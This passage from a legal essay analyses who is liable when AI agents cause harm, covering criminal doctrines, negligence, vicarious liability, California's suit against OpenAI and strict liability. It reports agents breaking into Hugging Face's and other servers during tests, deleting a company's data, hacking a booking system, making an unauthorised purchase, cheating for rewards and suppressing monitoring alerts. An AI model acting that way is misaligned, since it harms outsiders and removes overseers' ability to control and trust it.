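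Prosecutors can sometimes combine what several employees knew. In a 1987 case about the Bank of New England, which had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, an appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. On that approach, OpenAI may have known both what one team saw in May and what responders found in July, even if no single person knew both. But combined knowledge is not an intention to enter Hugging Face's servers, so the approach would matter more under an offence that required only knowledge of a risk.

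### Offences that need only recklessness

Some crimes are defined by their result rather than the method used. If the agents had shut down a hospital's systems and a patient had died, prosecutors could have considered manslaughter or reckless homicide. They would have had to prove that someone disregarded a serious risk to life, but not that anyone intended unauthorised access.

A California case over a fatal dog attack shows that a person can be convicted for what she knew and did, without proof of what the animals intended. Marjorie Knoller kept two large, aggressive dogs that she was not strong enough to control. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* counts about 30 incidents in which they threatened or attacked people or other dogs, and neighbours and professionals had warned her. She still walked them unmuzzled through her apartment building, where they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted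 her of murder and lesser offences, and the California Supreme Court later held that the murder charge required her to have been aware that she was endangering someone's life.

Companies have been harder to convict. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a burning Pinto, arguing that executives had knowingly left a dangerous fuel tank in the car to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming programme. That charge may well have been justified, but the driver had the least say in how the car worked and was the only one to face a criminal charge, as Elish's concept of the "moral crumple zone" would predict.

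Prosecutors also cannot easily charge a developer as an accomplice. Aiding a crime requires a purpose of helping it succeed, according to Just Security, which contrasts two cases. Executives of Backpage, a classified advertising site, went to prison or pleaded guilty after staff had edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them. A case against FedEx for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies collapsed during trial. FedEx had given those pharmacies the same service as its other customers. A developer that sells one general-purpose agent to all its customers looks more like FedEx. When a specification error causes the harm, there may also be no criminal customer whom the developer could have helped.

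### The responsible corporate officer

The doctrine in US domestic law closest to superior responsibility comes from food and drug regulation. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought medicines, relabelled them and sent them to doctors. Some were mislabelled or too weak. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four, although nobody had proved that he knew about the shipments. The majority acknowledged that the law placed the burden on someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

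The Court explained the doctrine further in 1975. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors had told him about unsanitary conditions at a Philadelphia warehouse, and later found rodents at one in Baltimore. He asked his staff, heard that the Baltimore manager was dealing with it, and thought there was nothing more useful he could do. Another inspection still found contaminated food. The Court upheld his conviction six to three.

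A prosecutor has to prove three things under the doctrine:

1. The company violated the statute, for example by holding food in a place where rodents could contaminate it.
2. The officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it.
3. He failed to do so.

The prosecutor does not have to prove that the officer knew of the violation or intended it, which makes the doctrine stricter than any of the four international standards of knowledge. Park was convicted even though he relied on competent staff, but he had already learned from problems in Philadelphia that his system was not working. By contrast, two of the judges who acquitted Bemba would have allowed a senior commander to rely on competent officers.

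An officer can defend himself by arguing that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. Once he produces evidence of this, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to do so. The defence is narrow. In a 1976 case about a Hawaiian food warehouse where birds had got at the rice, the defendants said they had tried other measures and planned to put up a wire cage, but the appeals court answered that they could have built it earlier. The Court in *Park* expected officers to look for violations and to set up measures that prevent them, so remaining ignorant does not help an officer's defence.

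The doctrine also avoids the problem of the underlying crime, because whatever caused the harm need not be the officer's subordinate or have any intent. In Park's case, rodents had contaminated food in a Baltimore warehouse. The contaminated food was a violation by itself, and the jury had to examine only the officer's conduct. A legislator could treat an escaped AI agent in the same way.

Penalties were originally light, and Park paid $50 on each of five counts. A first offence of this kind under the food and drug statute now carries up to a year in prison, and courts have sometimes imposed prison terms. In 2011 four executives of the medical device maker Synthes received between five and nine months for their part in unauthorised trials of a bone cement. Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company linked to a large salmonella outbreak in 2010, received three months each. An appeals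 court upheld those sentences in 2016, but the judges in the majority did not agree on the reason. One of them stressed that the DeCosters had themselves been negligent. The dissenting judge thought prison was unlawful without proof of a guilty mind.

Courts use the responsible corporate officer doctrine mainly for food, drugs and medical devices. Congress also mentions such officers in its clean air and clean water laws, where the offences usually require at least negligence. Hacking law has no equivalent, and judges could hardly create one because the statute's offences expressly require intent. If Congress created one, the natural defendant in the Hugging Face case would be whoever had the authority to delay the tests on 7 July. That officer could not plead ignorance of what the team saw in May. An impossibility defence would also be hard, because the officer could clearly have waited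 until someone was monitoring the agents.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that builders and operators of AI agents could face criminal and civil liability when the agents hack. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarises separate tests for the two groups.

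A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against hacking. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) similarly describes a duty to reasonably limit models' hacking skills.

The test for operators is less clear. 葉 writes that an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. Hawley has described the rule as liability for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The second standard could cover more operators, since very few know that their agent will hack somebody but a fair number may ignore a serious risk of it. The bill's "operators" also seem to include deployers, since Hawley speaks of users who deploy an agent.

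Suppose a small shop tells an agent to collect its competitors' prices, and the agent breaks into a competitor's server to get them. Under a knowledge test, the shop is not liable unless it expected the break-in. Under a recklessness test, it might be liable if the agent had done this before and the shop ran it again unchanged. The developer's liability would depend mainly on its safeguards, because it almost certainly knew that the agent could hack.

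The table compares the Act, as these accounts describe it, with the two older doctrines.

| Element | Superior responsibility | Responsible corporate officer | Act: operators | Act: developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Effective control of subordinates | Authority to prevent or correct the violation | Running the agent | Building the agent |
| Knowledge | From actual knowledge to "should have known", depending on the court and the superior | None | Knowledge or recklessness about hacking damage | Knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
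| Failure to act | No necessary and reasonable measures | Did not prevent or promptly correct the violation | No separate test | No reasonable safeguards |
| Underlying crime | A crime by a subordinate | A violation, often without any mental element | Hacking damage or loss | A hacking incident |
| Duty after the event | To punish or refer the crime | To correct the violation | None described | None described |

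The Act would not require a subordinate or a crime by that subordinate, the two elements of superior responsibility that stop it from working for machines. It would also drop the duty to punish or refer the crime. That change is less desirable, because a company that conceals an attack does wrong even if it could not have prevented the attack. Unlike superior responsibility, the Act would also cover a developer that had no control over the particular run.

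The knowledge test for developers excludes almost nobody, because leading developers measure their models' hacking ability and publish the results. International judges would also want some sign that the agent was inclined to misuse that ability. Without that requirement, the developer's guilt depends almost entirely on whether a jury thinks the safeguards were reasonable. This makes the offence very close to criminal negligence, and if the penalty includes prison, Congress should define a reasonable safeguard. For instance, a developer that publishes a model's weights needs to know whether it is liable if someone else later removes the safeguards.

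OpenAI would have fared badly under the developer test in July, because its filters were off and nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. But the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the Act could not be used to punish that attack. The Act would probably not cover the PocketOS case either. The deletion was an expensive mistake, but the agent used the company's own valid token on the company's own data, which is hardly hacking.

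Bailey doubts that the hacking law should be amended, because such laws are meant to be neutral about technology. This objection seems weak when the technology has changed who performs the act. A neutral alternative would be to punish anyone who recklessly releases software that breaks into other people's computers, whether or not it uses AI. This offence would also have covered Morris's program.

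News reports disagree about whether the bill had been introduced by early October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced it, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they had announced plans to. The bill was still only a proposal, and it conflicts with the White House's preference for existing liability law over new rules. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A related Hawley bill, the GUARD Act, has made more progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved it in April (Senator Hawley’s office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage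 in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves.

### Should executives face prison?

In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Murphy promised to make developers "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time". The argument is that fines alone can be too weak an incentive. Suppose that monitoring a test properly would cost a company $10 million, and that skipping it would create a 10% chance of an attack that would bring a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $5 million, so a company that cared only about money would skip the monitoring.

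Congress could correct that calculation by raising the fine above $100 million. The case for prison depends on the limits of fines. A start-up may be unable to pay, and in a rich company the shareholders pay while the executive who cut the monitoring keeps the bonus. A prison sentence falls on the executive who made the decision because the company cannot serve it for them.

The threat of prison works only if the law identifies the right person. A company cannot go to prison, and the published accounts of the Act do not explain how a prosecutor would connect a developer's guilt to a particular executive. Without a rule like the one in *Park*, which bases liability on a person's authority within the company, investigators may settle for the engineer named in the records of the run, who could be as convenient a defendant as the backup driver in Tempe.

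Severe penalties may also deter useful work. A food company loses little by being too careful about rodents, but an overly cautious AI developer might cancel the hacking tests that reveal how dangerous its models are, since realistic tests sometimes require switching safeguards off. The Act should protect such tests when they are properly contained. Its legal standard for safeguards could do that if juries applied it to the whole test setup, including isolation and monitoring.

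Criminal penalties could also discourage disclosure. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing old test records after OpenAI's disclosure, and that two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything. An executive who faces prison for what such a review finds has a reason not to order one. The reports behind Ohm's joke about a confession exist partly because OpenAI chose to publish so much. Reducing the penalty for prompt disclosure would help, as would making concealment a separate offence.

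Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risk assessment and who approved it. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It can also be the prosecution's strongest evidence if it shows that someone identified the danger and went ahead without precautions. Because the record helps careful officers but not reckless ones, there is good reason to require it by law.

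The remaining objection is that the doctrine in *Park* allows officers to be convicted, and so marked as wrongdoers, without proof that they knew or suspected anything was wrong. Small fines made this tolerable in 1975. It is much harder to defend when the sentence is months in prison and the danger comes from software whose behaviour its makers cannot fully predict. For AI agents, it would be fairer to reserve imprisonment for officers who had authority over a run, had been warned of the kind of harm that followed, and went ahead without reasonable precautions. Officers who were merely careless could face fines or a ban from running such tests, and their company could still owe the victims compensation.

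## Suing for carelessness or for the acts of an agent

A victim who sues for compensation has an easier task than a prosecutor. The victim normally only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and can sue a company without finding a guilty person inside it. The victim can argue that the company was itself negligent, or that it must pay for a wrong someone committed while working for it.

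Suppose a cold-storage company uses an AI agent to run its freezers. The shift manager tells the agent to cut the electricity bill as much as it can without spoiling any food. The agent lets the freezers warm by a few degrees every evening, when electricity is expensive. The food is fine, but one freezer holds a clinic's vaccines, and the warmth ruins $400,000 worth of them. The developer sold the agent, the storage company deployed it and the shift manager operated it.

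### Duty, breach, causation and damage

To win a negligence claim, the clinic must prove that a defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage of a kind courts compensate.

The storage company owed the clinic a duty of care because it had taken charge of the vaccines. The shift manager probably owed one too, but the clinic would have little reason to sue her, since her employer has more money and is liable for her carelessness anyway. The developer has never dealt with the clinic, but that is no longer a strong defence. In 1916 New York's highest court held that Buick owed a duty of care to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer and was hurt when a wheel collapsed.

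The duty is much weaker when the victim has lost only money. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, since the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. Many harms caused by software agents are also purely financial. The rental firms that could not find their bookings after the PocketOS deletion lost time and trade, and the law is unsettled on whether deleting data counts as damaging property. PocketOS itself had contracts with Cursor and Railway, and their terms may matter more than negligence law. The student whose meeting requests the correspondence agent declined has probably suffered no damage that a court would compensate.

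Breach means failing to take reasonable care. For the developer, that covers how it trained and tested the agent and what safeguards it built in. For the storage company, it covers the choice of which freezers the agent could control and within what limits. For the shift manager, it covers her wording and supervision, and the standard is what a reasonable person in her job would have done, not what an AI researcher would have noticed.

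Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is not too remote. More than one party can cause the same harm, so the developer does not escape liability just because the manager's instruction was also careless. A later mistake by someone else usually breaks the link only if it was hard to foresee, and a developer can easily foresee that customers will word instructions badly.

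A claim against the deployer tends to be easier to prove. The clinic can show fairly easily that a fixed temperature limit would have saved the vaccines, but it needs the developer's records, and probably an expert, to show that better training would have saved them. Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, as an English court did in an 1863 case where a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. That inference requires that such accidents rarely happen without carelessness, which is hard to say of specification errors.

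### Weighing a precaution against the risk

In 1947 a US appeals court had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away, as he had been for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

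B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. The benefit is then the reduction in probability, from P₀ to P₁, multiplied by the loss:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Suppose the agent has a 1% chance each year of ruining the vaccines. A lock that keeps every freezer within the temperature range its contents need would cost $2,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2%. Its benefit is (0.01 − 0.002) × $400,000 = $3,200 a year, so the storage company is careless if it doesn't install the lock. Having a person approve every temperature change would cost another $60,000 a year and cut the chance further, to 0.05%. This further reduction is worth only $600 a year, so skipping the approvals is not careless.

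A careful company therefore installs the lock and stops there, which leaves a 0.2% chance of disaster. If the disaster happens, the clinic bears the whole $400,000 because nobody was careless. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, gives a small example of such a risk. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against such purchases. Haykel concludes that agents may cause harm even without grossly negligent design.

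This also happens without AI, since careful drivers hurt people and sometimes owe them nothing. But drivers and pedestrians impose risks on each other, while the clinic gets none of the money the storage company saves on electricity.

### Which accident must be foreseeable?

Specification errors also make P hard to define. The harm must be foreseeable in kind but not in detail, much as in the criminal cases on what a superior had reason to know. In 1963 the House of Lords decided a Scottish case in which workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and it exploded and burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so he won. A year later, English judges rejected the claim of a factory worker who was burned when a cover fell into a vat of hot liquid and caused an eruption, because they thought a splash was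 foreseeable but an eruption was not. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and they seem to differ mainly in how broadly the judges described the accident.

The storage company would describe its accident narrowly, as a manager saying "food" when one freezer held vaccines. If the chance of that was one in 10,000 a year, then P × L is only $40, and even the $2,000 lock looks too expensive. The clinic would say that the agent saved electricity in a way that spoiled something, which has a 1% chance. The clinic's description is better because the lock protects against every accident that fits it, whatever the manager says. An even broader description, such as "the agent does something harmful", would be true of every agent, and the only precaution against it would be not using one. A sensible rule is to describe the accident broadly enough to include everything the precaution protects against,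 but no more broadly than that.

Often nobody knows P for a new model, but this matters less when the precaution is nearly free. PocketOS could have kept its powerful token away from the agent at almost no cost, so a court would not need to know whether the chance of a deletion was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Not knowing P matters more for a developer's large investments, but there the benefit is added up across all customers. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 million a year and saves each of 5,000 customers an expected loss of $400. No single customer would pay for the safeguard, but the total benefit is $2 million, so a developer who leaves it out is careless by Hand's test.

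A developer may answer that no other company uses the safeguard either. Hand rejected that argument in 1932, in a case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Most tugs had none, but he held that a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care, so common practice is only evidence of what is reasonable.

A company's own documents can greatly strengthen a claim about design. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* discusses two verdicts against Meta, by juries in New Mexico and California, that were based on how the company had built its platforms rather than on what users had posted. The New Mexico jury saw internal warnings from employees, which Meta had disregarded. The article predicts similar reasoning in the insurer Nippon Life's case against OpenAI, where OpenAI's system card may serve as evidence. For specification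 errors, the nearest equivalent would be a training record showing that staff knew they were rewarding bad behaviour and continued. OpenAI says it found the rewards for cheating only after the July attack, which would make such a claim harder to prove.

### Paying for an employee's wrong

Under vicarious liability, the storage company must pay for its shift manager's carelessness even if it trained her well and could not have known what she would type. The clinic must prove that she was an employee or in a similar position, that she committed a tort (a civil wrong), and that she did so within the scope of her job.

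That scope can include things the employer has forbidden. In 1862 an English court held a London bus company liable when one of its drivers pulled across a rival's bus to block it. The company had forbidden this in writing, but the driver was still doing his job, though badly and aggressively. In 2020, by contrast, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an internal auditor published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

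If AI agents were employees, the ones that attacked Hugging Face would resemble the bus driver, because they used forbidden means to do the task OpenAI had given them and were not acting on a grudge.

Employers are liable for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, but AI agents are not employees, so this rule helps a victim only when a human was careless. It still covers many specification errors, because the person who wrote the instruction or set the permission is usually an employee. Extending the rule to AI agents would matter when all the humans behaved reasonably, or when nobody can prove which of them was careless.

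The main argument for extending employers' liability to cover AI agents is the same as for extending a company's criminal liability. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, since otherwise businesses would have an incentive to replace employees with machines to escape liability for mistakes. The legal scholar Anat Lior drew the analogy with employees in 2020. An extension would also spare victims the expense of finding out what happened inside a model. And the deployer chose to use the agent and profits from it, which is much of the reason employers are liable for what their employees do.

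The most serious obstacle is that a machine cannot commit a tort. A court or legislature could solve this by asking whether the same act would have been a tort if an employee had done it. An employee who warmed up vaccines without checking what was in the freezer would be careless, so the storage company would have to pay. But a secretary who misjudged the importance of a student's request would commit no tort, so the group head would owe the student nothing.

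This test works less well for conduct that has no human equivalent. Suppose an agent adjusts 10,000 freezers every second and spoils less stock overall than people did, but occasionally makes a mistake that no person would make. Those mistakes are careless by the human standard but may not be by the standard of a reasonable agent, and to apply the second standard the court would again need experts to testify about how good such agents ought to be. The human standard seems better as a minimum. It is fair to ask a company that replaces its staff to guarantee at least the care that it owed through them, even if the agent causes less harm on average.

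Another obstacle comes from agency law, which governs when one person can act for another. A human agent agrees to act for a principal and owes the principal loyalty. An AI agent can do neither in the legal sense. The *Restatement* of US agency law, an influential summary published in 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. Loyalty is very important between principal and agent, but it is hard to see why it should matter to the clinic, since the owner of the rival bus in 1862 did not need to prove that the driver was loyal.

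*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) lists uncertainty about who the principal is among the known problems with agentic AI. The freezer agent takes its standing instructions from the developer, its limits from the storage company and its task from the shift manager. Courts have faced this problem with workers whom one firm lends to another. In 2005 English appeal judges held two firms vicariously liable for a fitter's mate who crawled through a duct and flooded a factory, because both firms were entitled to control how he worked. By that reasoning, the storage company would nearly always be a principal. The developer would be one only if it kept real control over the agent while it was in use, which is more plausible when the developer runs the model on its own servers than when it has published the weights.

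### How this differs from superior responsibility

An employer can have to pay for harm an employee causes even if the employer did nothing wrong, whereas a commander is responsible only for his own fault. Liability without fault is easier to accept for an employer, who only has to pay money and can insure against it.

Both doctrines depend on a wrong by the subordinate, but civil judges are freer than ICC judges to relax that requirement, because vicarious liability has grown largely by analogy. In 2016, for instance, the UK Supreme Court applied it to a prisoner working in a prison kitchen who dropped a sack on the catering manager. Prisoners are not employees, but the court thought the relationship was similar enough to employment. Extending the doctrine to an AI agent would be a much larger step, because the prisoner was a person who could be negligent.

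### When a system's words count as the company's

Courts and tribunals have had less trouble with cases about what AI systems write. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could apply within 90 days of travelling, so he bought full-price tickets. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to ask before they travelled. According to Schneier, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, as Haykel describes. Moffatt received about 800 Canadian dollars.

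In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada itself had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The case is sometimes taken to show that a chatbot is like an employee, but the finding was about the airline's own carelessness. The decision does not bind other courts.

In June 2026 a German court went further in a case about Google's AI-written search summaries. According to Schneier, Google argued that users can check the summaries themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". If the ruling survives, Google will be liable for false summaries much as a newspaper is for false articles. Schneier estimates that the summaries are wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean some 16,000 errors a second if every Google search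 produced a summary, though most of the errors harm nobody.

These rulings matter for AI agents because under them a company cannot excuse itself by saying that the machine acted on its own. They extend naturally to contracts. Almost every US state has adopted a model law under which programs can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. But a customer cannot hold a company to an offer he knows is a mistake. In 2023 users manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a car worth about $70,000 for one dollar, and a court would very likely have refused to enforce the sale.

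These rulings extend less easily to an agent's other acts. A false statement can be a wrong in itself once a court has decided whose statement it is. But if a court decided that the break-in at Hugging Face was OpenAI's act, it would still have to decide whether OpenAI had committed a tort. The closest tort, trespass to another's property by interfering with a computer, normally requires intent, and OpenAI's staff had none. Hugging Face would probably have to sue for negligence and prove that OpenAI should have contained or monitored the agents. Both rulings also concern the company that offered the system to the public, so they give little guidance on the liability of a developer that sold the system to somebody else.

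### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition rather than negligence or vicarious liability, so the state does not have to prove that an AI agent committed a wrong or was anyone's subordinate.

In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. A polluting factory is the classic example. The interference must be both substantial and unreasonable, and deciding whether it is unreasonable involves weighing the harm against the social value of the defendant's conduct. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports Bonta's theory that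 how OpenAI develops and tests models endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. Debevoise's *California Judge Allows Public Nuisance Claims Against Social Media Companies* (2024) notes that several state supreme courts and federal appeals courts have refused to apply it beyond harms connected with property. The judge in the social media case nevertheless let school districts' claims proceed under the laws of states that had not ruled out a broader use. California's courts have been fairly receptive to such claims. In 2017 an appeals court there held paint companies liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous.

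OpenAI could say that the Hugging Face attack ended in July, so there is nothing left to stop. The state has a decent answer, because it treats the testing itself as the nuisance and the attack as one result. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents from the complaint, at the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, and says OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts. It is less clear that many separate break-ins amount to an interference with the public as a whole. In the complaint, the state argues that they do, because everyone with an internet-connected computer has to bear the cost of protection.

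California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" means likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told people it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments while it was not following its own policies. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) adds that OpenAI allegedly lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The deception claim looks like the stronger of the two because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, without deciding how much risk from AI research is reasonable. But the claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, so a company that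 had tested just as dangerously and promised nothing might not be liable under it.

The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the surrender of profits from the practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the attack, each entity would owe about $44 million (17,600 × $2,500). Since the claim is about deception, the court might instead count misleading statements or the people who received them, and the total could be much smaller or much larger. None of these remedies would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

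OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. These steps give a judge reason to order less in an injunction, but they are no defence to the claim that earlier statements were misleading. Pusateri also complained that the suit singles OpenAI out, which is no better a defence than the tug owners' point about radios. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

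The nonprofits may find it harder than the state to get their case heard, because private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves. In September 2025, a federal court dismissed a public nuisance claim that a Hawaii resident had brought against OpenAI on his own. The court found that he lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the case, but let him amend most of his claims (Midpage, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). State attorneys general do not face this obstacle, and they can also plead carelessness. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, includes negligence and gross negligence among its ten counts and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (National Law Review, 2026).

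California's case has barely begun. On 22 November Bonta defended it in his newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). News coverage up to that date mentioned no ruling and no response from OpenAI in court.

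## Suing without proving carelessness

A cold-storage company could fit a temperature lock to its freezers, take every other reasonable precaution and still ruin a clinic's vaccines. The clinic would get nothing in a negligence claim. Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for harm even if nobody was careless or intended it. Legal systems mostly reserve this rule for people who sell defective products or carry on unusually dangerous activities.

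### What makes a product defective

American product liability took its modern form in 1963, in a case brought by William Greenman. He had been using a home woodworking machine when a piece of wood flew out and struck his forehead. California's Supreme Court held the manufacturer strictly liable for selling a defective machine, reasoning that manufacturers should bear the costs of such injuries because injured people are powerless to protect themselves.

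US courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect is present in every unit, because the design itself is unsafe. A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning that would have made it reasonably safe.

A specification error looks most like a design defect, since the agent does what its maker built it to do. To prove a design defect, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. One obvious alternative design would have been an agent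 that reported the class was full. The developer could hardly blame the user's wording, because people often phrase requests that way.

A specification error can count as a defect if the developer made it or should have built the agent to handle it. If the error lies entirely in a bizarre instruction, or in a permission that only the deployer could set, the agent may not be defective.

Proving a design defect takes much the same evidence as proving carelessness. If a safeguard would cost a developer $1 million a year and save its customers $2 million, a careful developer would include it, and a design without it is probably defective. But the claimant only has to show that the product is defective, not who at the company should have thought of the safeguard. California's courts have made these claims easier since a 1978 decision. Once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the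 manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which is a large advantage to the claimant when the developer holds all the records.

An AI agent may not legally count as a product. According to Lanphear, a product liability lawyer, US courts traditionally treated software as a service, which often ruled out strict liability, but recent decisions have let some claims involving AI systems proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* gives the example of *Garcia v. Character.AI*, about a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's death. In 2025, the judge let the claim proceed to the extent that it concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. This distinction should help people harmed by agents, because deleting a database or breaking into a server does not express an idea.

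PocketOS would still have trouble with such a claim. Railway's instant deletion was arguably a defective design, since its dashboard already offered a safer design. But American product liability normally excludes purely financial loss, which judges leave to the contract between the parties.

### Unusually dangerous activities

In the 1860s a Lancashire mill owner named John Rylands had a reservoir built on his land. The water burst through disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but in 1868 the House of Lords made him pay. American courts apply a similar rule to blasting and to storing explosives. An influential modern summary of US law sets two conditions:

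1. The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.
2. The activity is not one of common usage.

Under a rule about dangerous activities, the victim does not have to show a defect or a sale. This matters for the Hugging Face attack because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Product liability is designed for products that reach the market, so it fits an internal test badly, but a rule about dangerous activities could cover the test itself.

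But the July tests would probably not meet the first condition. The harm was not physical, and reasonable care might have prevented it. In 1990 the appeals judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to a toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car near Chicago, because ordinary care could have prevented it. By that reasoning, evidence that monitoring would have stopped OpenAI's agents weakens the case for strict liability. The second condition excludes most office agents because they are now in very common use.

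The rule also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In 1954 Washington's Supreme Court rejected a claim by a mink farmer whose animals had killed their young after blasting two miles away frightened them. Explosives are dangerous because of flying debris and shock, and the court did not think that danger included frightening animals.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that strict liability could give AI developers a reason to account for risks to outsiders. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Calo seems right about ordinary agents, but Weil's view is more plausible for tests of the most dangerous abilities. Even then, a court would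 need evidence that careful testers still cause serious accidents.

### The EU's revised directive

European legislators have gone further than American judges. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software is a product. Software includes AI systems and software as a service, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), so a developer cannot avoid the rules by running an agent on its own servers and selling access. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside commercial activity.

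The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* describes a correction to the original text, which gave a date one day later. Member states have to write the directive into national law, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found uneven progress in June. A country's delay is a problem for victims, because nobody can enforce a directive directly against a private company.

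Suppose a woman in Lyon tells a newly released agent to free up space on her laptop. It permanently deletes 20 years of family photographs because they are the largest files. She must prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

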